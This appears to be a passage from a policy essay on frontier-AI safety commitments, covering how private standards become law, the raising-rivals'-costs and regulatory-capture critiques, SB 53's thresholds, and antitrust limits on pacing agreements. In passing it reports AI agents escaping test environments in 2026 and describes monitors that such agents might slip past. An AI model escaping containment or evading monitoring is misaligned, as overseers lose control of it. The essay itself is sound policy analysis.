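Accounts of how private standards become law also tend to focus on the standards that survived. They seldom mention the less successful attempts to standardise boilers that preceded the ASME code. A fair estimate would require listing codes before their outcomes are known, then following each one for perhaps 20 years. Nash's list of environmental codes that American trade associations imposed on their members would be a reasonable starting point. But she observes that such codes arise in industries that people distrust or consider unsafe. Those industries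 are more likely to face new laws anyway, so even a high rate of codification wouldn't show that the codes caused the laws.

### What made adoption easier

The boiler and payment-card cases are more useful for seeing which conditions helped legislators to act.

| Condition | Boilers | Payment cards | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable tests | Engineers could measure pressure and the strength of materials | Assessors could check what data a shop stored | Developers can score some dangerous abilities but have no agreed limit on acceptable risk |
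| Frequent accidents | More than 2,000 explosions in a decade | Repeated thefts of card data | Several break-ins by agents and many claims about chatbots, but no mass-casualty disaster |
| Someone with money at stake | Insurers | Banks that had to replace cards | Some specialist insurers, while others are excluding AI risks |
| Separate standards body | An engineering society that included users and officials | The card networks, which imposed rules on shops | Developers write most frameworks themselves |

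Payment card rules had a political advantage in becoming law that frontier AI commitments lack. The card networks wrote rules that shops had to follow, and banks lost money when shops broke them, so the banks had good reason to support a law like Minnesota's. AI developers write rules for themselves, and most people whom a future accident might injure can't organise in advance because they don't know they will be affected.

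Nuclear power has strict standards although serious accidents are rare, so an industry doesn't need frequent accidents to develop them. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on how well they manage risk, not only on whether they meet the minimum rules. But nuclear operators also need a federal licence, and the regulator can shut them down. No American agency has comparable power over frontier AI developers. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through tort law, but this overstates the effect of standards that serve only as evidence.

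Waiting for an accident before legislating is a worse strategy when the accident could be enormous. Wildeford cites the 1911 collapse of the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania, which killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. He points out that a society can learn from disasters only if enough of it survives them. He also worries that AI is moving too fast for voluntary practice to become law. SB 53 partly eases that worry, because California passed it quickly and before any AI catastrophe. But it required developers to have a plan without specifying what tests the plan must contain.

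A specific legal duty seems most likely for isolating AI agents during testing. Agents have escaped their test environments several times in 2026, an inspector can check whether a test machine has a route to the internet, and the victims include businesses that can lobby for a rule. A detailed standard for preventing help with biological weapons would be harder to write, because testers can't safely observe the full harm and insurers have no series of past attacks to base a price on.

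## Whether safety commitments keep competitors out

A law requiring developers to isolate their test agents might cost a small company almost as much as it would cost OpenAI, but the small company would have far less revenue. Critics suspect that the leading developers promote safety rules partly for this reason, and accuse them of building a moat, a lasting advantage that makes it hard for competitors to enter a market or catch up.

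A voluntary commitment can't keep competitors out by itself, because it binds only the company that made it and usually adds to that company's costs. It hurts competitors only if someone else, such as a legislature, a customer or a court, starts to expect the same precautions from everyone.

### How one company's promise could burden another

A legislature could make the leading developers' promises mandatory, which would impose a fixed cost on every company. It could also favour incumbents by writing the law around methods they already use. Dean Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards that frontier developers might adopt, but notes that it is often infeasible for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An emergency shutdown rule, which California's expert panel has recommended, could create a similar problem. OpenAI can switch off a model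 on its own servers, but even a well-funded developer can't recall copies from thousands of private computers.

Customers could keep new competitors out even without a law. A bank that can't judge for itself whether a model is safe may buy only from a company with a detailed safety framework and a long safety record. A new company might have an equally safe model but lack that record.

Courts could also keep competitors out by treating the largest developers' precautions as the standard of care. Negligence law generally doesn't excuse a careless defendant because it was short of money, so a small company might have to match precautions it couldn't afford or risk a ruinous judgment.

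*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a company might accept extra costs to raise those of its competitors. A company that tries to drive out competitors by selling below cost loses money at once and may never recover it. Raising competitors' costs can be profitable immediately, even if none of them leaves the market, because they produce less and the dominant firm can then raise its price or sell more. One method is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

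The strategy pays if the dominant firm's price rises by more than its own average cost. In their model, one dominant firm competes with many small ones. If the dominant firm keeps its output constant, then:

*price increase = increase in rivals' marginal cost ÷ (1 + d ÷ (s × (1 − m)))*

Suppose a dominant firm has 60% of the market, and a 1% rise in price leads buyers to cut their purchases by 1% and rivals to increase their output by 2%. A rule that adds $1 to rivals' marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit) then raises the price by about 44 cents, so the dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than that. If buyers can more easily go elsewhere and would cut their purchases by 3% instead, the price rises by only 21 cents. An American incumbent would therefore gain less from a rule if its customers could switch to foreign open-weight models that the rule didn't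 affect.

Much of the cost of AI compliance is fixed, because a developer pays about the same for a safety framework or an audit however many customers it has. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory of raising rivals' costs concentrated on variable costs. A fixed cost protects incumbents mainly by causing some rivals to leave the market or never enter it, so its effect depends on its size relative to what an entrant can spend.

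A company might also exceed the current rules because it expects stricter ones to follow. In *Inducing Innovation in the Environmental Technology of Oligopolistic Firms* (2002), Innes and Bial found that competing polluters have a reason to develop cleaner technology if doing so could raise their rivals' costs. Under the policy they recommend, a successful inventor tells the government about its discovery even though it will then face a stricter standard itself. Similarly, an AI developer could publish an impressive test and show that it is affordable, giving legislators a reason to require it. The strategy would work only if the developer could run the test more cheaply than its rivals.

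Such a motive wouldn't necessarily make the rule bad for the public. Puller points out that companies also have an incentive to hide or avoid cleaner technology, so that regulators don't tighten the standard. The chance to burden a rival counteracts that incentive and can reduce the harm to society. A developer could therefore support a safety law for selfish reasons and still make people safer.

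### A $20 million compliance cost

Suppose a safety law costs each developer $20 million a year. That would pay for 20 specialists at $500,000 each and leave $10 million for outside auditors and computing. The table shows the effect on three companies, with and without an exemption for those earning $500 million or less.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
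| $40 billion | 0.05% | $20 million |
| $500 million | 4% | Nothing, until revenue rises above $500 million |
| $200 million | 10% | Nothing |

Without an exemption, the smallest company, with $200 million in revenue, would pay 200 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest, and the cost might consume its entire profit. An exemption like the one in SB 53 would spare it that cost, but a company with $501 million in revenue would still pay almost 80 times as large a share as the largest.

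The burden also jumps at the threshold. A company whose revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million would earn $2 million more and owe $20 million. This would matter less to a fast-growing company. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. At that rate, revenue doubles about every three months, and the burden would fall from 4% to 2% of revenue in that time. A company that stayed just above the threshold for years would be hurt most.

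A revenue threshold also exempts companies with ample funding but little revenue. AMI Labs, the start-up AI researcher Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, raised €1 billion in a day, according to TechCentral.ie. It could spend much of that on a powerful model before its revenue reached $500 million. Legislators who want to protect new companies have to accept that some of those companies will be able to build dangerous models with fewer obligations.

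Ball warns that a fixed threshold based only on computing power, though meant for frontier models, will eventually cover ordinary ones, including those of smaller companies that may be unable to comply. The revenue test in SB 53 partly avoids this problem, because small companies that cross the computing threshold still won't need a framework.

### When the jury sets the standard

The exemption in SB 53 doesn't bind a jury. If a small developer's model injures someone, the plaintiff can still compare the developer's precautions with those of OpenAI or Google.

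*Torts and Innovation* (Parchomovsky and Stein, 2008) argues that judging care by custom taxes companies that invent new methods and subsidises those that copy old ones. In its example, a doctor invents a better way to stabilise the heads of people with back injuries. The new method costs the same as the customary one but permanently injures 20 of every 1,000 patients instead of 50. Doctors who use the customary method may defeat every lawsuit because they followed accepted practice, while those who use the new method may have to compensate everyone it injures. Doctors who want to avoid damages would therefore choose the customary method, even though it injures more people.

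A small AI developer could face the same problem. Suppose it invents an automated monitor that detects more escape attempts by AI agents than the human reviewers its larger competitors employ. If an agent gets past the monitor and someone sues, the plaintiff will ask why the company had no human reviewers. The company would need expert witnesses to explain why its method was better, while a large competitor could defend itself by pointing to common practice.

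The argument is strongest in medicine. In an ordinary negligence case custom is only evidence, so the small company could defend itself by proving that the monitor was safer. Frontier developers also have few settled customs to depart from. The small company's main disadvantage would be the cost of proving its case. Parchomovsky and Stein suggest either ignoring custom and comparing costs and benefits directly, much as the Hand formula does, or giving innovations the same legal status as custom. Henderson (2016) is more optimistic, arguing in *Torts v. Technology* that tort law accommodates disruptive innovation.

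Evidence from medical implants suggests that liability can also hurt companies further down the supply chain. Galasso and Luo, in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a sharp rise in liability risk for American companies that supplied polymers for implants. Innovation in implants fell substantially, but the suppliers' patenting did not change significantly. A frontier developer worried about lawsuits might likewise refuse to supply its model to medical start-ups. Those start-ups may compete with products the developer wants to sell, even though they aren't rival model developers.

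No small AI developer appears to have lost a negligence case because it lacked a larger company's precautions, but the risk of such a lawsuit may still influence investors.

### The accusation of regulatory capture

The best-known accusation came in October 2025, when David Sacks, a venture investor who was then President Trump's AI adviser, said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains enough influence over its rules to make them serve its interests. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

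LeCun, then still at Meta, made a similar accusation that November, after Anthropic reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had used its models for cyber-espionage. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* quotes his warning: "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He thought they wanted open-source models "regulated out of existence".

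Venture investors have argued for years that AI safety measures could keep competitors out. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned of "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that another investor, Gavin Baker, accused Anthropic in August 2026 of a "maximalist" vision in which only it and the US government would decide who could use extremely powerful AI. David Sacks then said that a regulatory agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval".

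The critics have commercial interests too. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, and Meta released open-weight models while LeCun worked there. Those interests are as relevant as Anthropic's, though they don't make the critics wrong.

Amodei's best reply in 2025 was that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the revenue exemption in SB 53. He told KQED that "we don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition". He also argued that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. This argument is weaker because a start-up that builds an app with Claude isn't competing with Claude, so Anthropic could want more start-ups like that and still want fewer rival model developers.

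In his August 2026 reply, quoted by Kahn, Amodei said that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies while "advantaging" smaller ones. Kahn defends regulation by comparing AI with restaurants. Large chains probably find health rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that safety rules and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so even a modest extra barrier might matter more in AI.

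Large companies also cite harm to start-ups when they oppose regulation. AINews reports that while SB 53 was pending, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, sent California's governor a letter urging him not to drive start-ups out of the state. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, called the letter "filled with misleading garbage about SB 53". The bill's main duties applied to OpenAI but not to the small companies Lehane said he was worried about.

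Earlier research suggests that the opposite kind of capture may be more common. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. The experts mainly worried that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. Fifteen described companies influencing which problems policymakers discuss, 13 described direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academics. These opinions predate SB 53 and don't measure what companies achieved, but the later weakening of that bill gives them some support.

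### Who supported which rules

If safety laws reliably protected incumbents, most incumbents should support them. The record since 2024 is mixed.

| Law or bill | Supporters in the industry | Opponents in the industry |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, vetoed in 2024 | Elon Musk, and Anthropic with reservations after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Anthropic | Technology trade groups |
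| SB 3444, Illinois, 2026 | OpenAI at first | Anthropic |
| Competing bills in Massachusetts, 2026 | Anthropic for the stricter bill, OpenAI for the weaker one | |

SB 1047 would have required safety testing for many models that cost more than $100 million to develop. Amodei told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that he wasn't certain, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Three of the richest AI companies opposed the bill, even though their poorer competitors would have found it harder to follow. They apparently expected the direct cost to exceed any benefit from burdening those competitors.

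Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly, according to The Decoder. Its support could reflect sincere belief in the law, commercial calculation or both, because it already did most of what SB 53 requires. The companies' other choices are just as hard to interpret. In Illinois, Anthropic backed SB 3261, which Munis describes as making developers liable if their models cause a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The bill would probably cost OpenAI more than Anthropic, because OpenAI offers a version of ChatGPT for teenagers while Anthropic requires users of its own chatbot to be adults. Anthropic's advantage would therefore be over another incumbent rather than a new company.

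*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) reports that in Massachusetts, Anthropic supported independent testing every six months and lawsuits by the state attorney general, while OpenAI endorsed a bill without those provisions. This suggests that the two companies have no common plan for state law. OpenAI's endorsement of the matching laws in California, New York and Illinois is easier to explain, because a company that already must follow a rule in one state loses little if other states apply the same rule to its competitors.

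The accusation is most persuasive about open-weight models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI and Anthropic warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, organised a letter urging Washington not to restrict them. OpenAI signed it after first abstaining, but Anthropic didn't sign.

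Amodei denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he conceded a ban would shield American developers from competition but said this "has never been my goal". He instead wanted tighter controls on advanced chips, compulsory safety tests for sufficiently capable open and closed models, and a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a more advanced one.

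These policies could still protect Anthropic from competition. Distillation is a cheap way to catch up, so stopping it would raise competitors' costs whether or not it improved security. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) considers Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies. Compulsory testing is easier to defend if the test measures what a model can do. An open-weight developer can pass such a test but could never comply with a rule requiring it to withdraw a model after release.

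### Competition since 2023

No frontier developer appears to have published what it spends to comply with SB 53, so nobody can say how close $20 million is to the real figure. The extra cost was probably small for companies that already published frameworks, but it would be higher for a company that had to build a safety team from nothing.

For companies trying to train the most powerful models, the cost of computing is almost certainly a much larger barrier than the cost of compliance. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and would exceed $1 billion by 2027. A $20 million compliance bill would be 2% of that.

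Compliance costs could matter more to companies that find cheaper training methods. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. A $20 million compliance bill would have been more than three times as much. But V3 used about a thirtieth of the computing at which SB 53 begins to apply, so DeepSeek would have owed nothing. Fixed compliance costs would become a serious barrier if legislators lowered both the computing threshold and the $500 million revenue threshold, or if companies using cheap training methods passed both.

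xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, all founded in 2023, have entered the market since the White House pledges. They had unusually rich backers, including Musk, a Chinese hedge fund and the technology group Alibaba. Their success shows that safety commitments didn't close the market, but it doesn't show that an ordinary start-up could enter it.

Market shares have also changed quickly. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates each supplier's share of business spending on access to language models. OpenAI's share fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. OpenAI evidently had no lasting protection from competitors in that market. But the three companies' combined share rose from 69% to 88%, so smaller suppliers' share fell. SB 53 can't explain that change, because it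 didn't take effect until 2026.

Open-weight developers seem to have come closer to the leaders. In *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), the research group Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, it put the average gap at about three months. The two estimates used different measures, so the gap may have narrowed less than they suggest. In 2026, Just Security described Chinese developers as "only months behind U.S. companies". Such short gaps are hard to reconcile with strong barriers to competitors. They are weaker evidence about conditions for American start-ups, because many of the best open-weight models come from China, where state safety laws are difficult to enforce.

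There is little evidence that business customers pay extra for safety. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $65 billion in 2026, and Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that attributes the growth partly to strong demand for its coding tools. A company might prefer Anthropic because it trusts the model with its code, or simply because it thinks the model writes better code. Anthropic has told investors that the returns on its safety spending are unclear.

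Warnings about danger can attract customers or drive them away. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* quotes Sam Altman, who described Anthropic's approach as "We have built a bomb, we are about to drop it on your head", followed by the sale of a bomb shelter. He called this "incredible marketing". But in June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled the model for all users worldwide. The episode led the British government to examine the consequences of losing access to American models. Customers who want a dependable supply could conclude that a model with a dangerous reputation is a commercial risk.

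### The comparison with European privacy law

People who expect AI rules to protect large companies often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites and the technology companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after the law took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU users had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained relative to their competitors.

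Most of that change was gone by the end of 2018, although it persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators had examined most closely. The effect on new products may have been more serious. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store and that the number of new apps fell by half.

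The GDPR is a poor guide to the cost of AI safety commitments. It is compulsory and covers organisations of almost every size, whereas a voluntary commitment applies only to the developer that makes it, and SB 53 exempts smaller developers from its main duties. The GDPR also restricts the use of personal data, which many apps and advertisers needed for their basic business, while publishing a safety framework doesn't limit a developer's access to chips or data.

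The research is more useful for understanding cautious customers. Under the GDPR, websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, although the law didn't require them to choose Google. Hospitals and banks might do the same with AI if they feared liability for a supplier's mistakes. An exemption for small developers wouldn't help, because it wouldn't protect their customers from liability. An affordable independent certificate would help a small developer more, as long as its larger competitors didn't control the test.

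### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law gives companies more freedom to lobby than to make private agreements, including standards they write themselves. Companies may generally ask legislators for a law that would hurt their competitors, even if that is their purpose. So if Sacks is right that Anthropic wants regulations that only it can easily meet, its lobbying is probably still legal.

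*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a dishonest use of the ASME boiler code. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water ran low. Hydrolevel won an important customer with a competing device that included a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller vice president sat on the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a question about time delays, and the chairman then drafted the answer, which suggested that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the answer to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. The Supreme Court held ASME liable because its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority.

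In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the National Electrical Code. They recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies argued that this counted as petitioning government, since states and cities routinely adopted the code. The Court rejected this claim to antitrust immunity because the association was a private body whose members included companies with an interest in restraining competition.

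These cases matter to the signatories of the White House Accord, who are due to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. If their engineers met and declared a small competitor's containment method unsafe without testing it, and customers stopped buying from that competitor, it could sue the companies and perhaps any organisation that published the standard. A government official's presence at the meeting wouldn't automatically protect them. The companies would reduce their legal risk if they judged methods by their test results, invited smaller developers to take part and gave reasons for rejecting a method.

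Agreements to slow AI development carry a greater legal risk. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that frontier developers pace their work so that safety research could keep up. As Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had already explained, each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but any company that slows down alone could lose its position to the others. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge to pause. An agreement would solve this problem, but it might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against anticompetitive agreements. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a plaintiff or regulator could describe it as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

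Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him as saying that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules under an antitrust waiver.

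Ferguson was right to focus on the combination. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to slow down, Cohere and Moonshot AI could keep working and catch up. The agreement would protect the leaders only if their competitors had to slow down too, either because of a law or because the leaders controlled something they needed. Even without that protection, the agreement might hurt customers by making them wait longer for better models.

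Arguing that slower development is safer might not be enough to defend the agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the AI companies have described their plan badly. In his view, they should have emphasised joint safety protocols and presented slower releases as merely a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output overall and that existing doctrine protects it.

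Companies must also avoid agreeing to do no more than a common minimum. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to exceed the legal requirements. AI developers would have a much better defence if they agreed on a minimum level of testing than if they agreed not to test beyond it.

The companies disagree about whether they need new protection. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but Lehane saw no need for one and said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been working together on safety for several weeks. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, also thinks legitimate safety work needs no exemption. In October, however, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and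 federal regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown.

Legal uncertainty may already be discouraging useful cooperation. Just Security reports that American developers aren't working together to stop distillation because they fear antitrust law. But a joint effort would also protect them from cheaper competitors, so it isn't clearly harmless safety work. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said jointly that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. That statement would help developers share details of an escaped agent's methods, but it doesn't settle whether they may discuss release dates or the pace of development.

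Congress or the agencies could limit the danger to competition by allowing developers to agree on a published safety test but not on a timetable for releasing models. A small company whose model passed the test could release it immediately, even if OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were still failing. Under an agreed timetable, the company would have to wait no matter how safe its model was.
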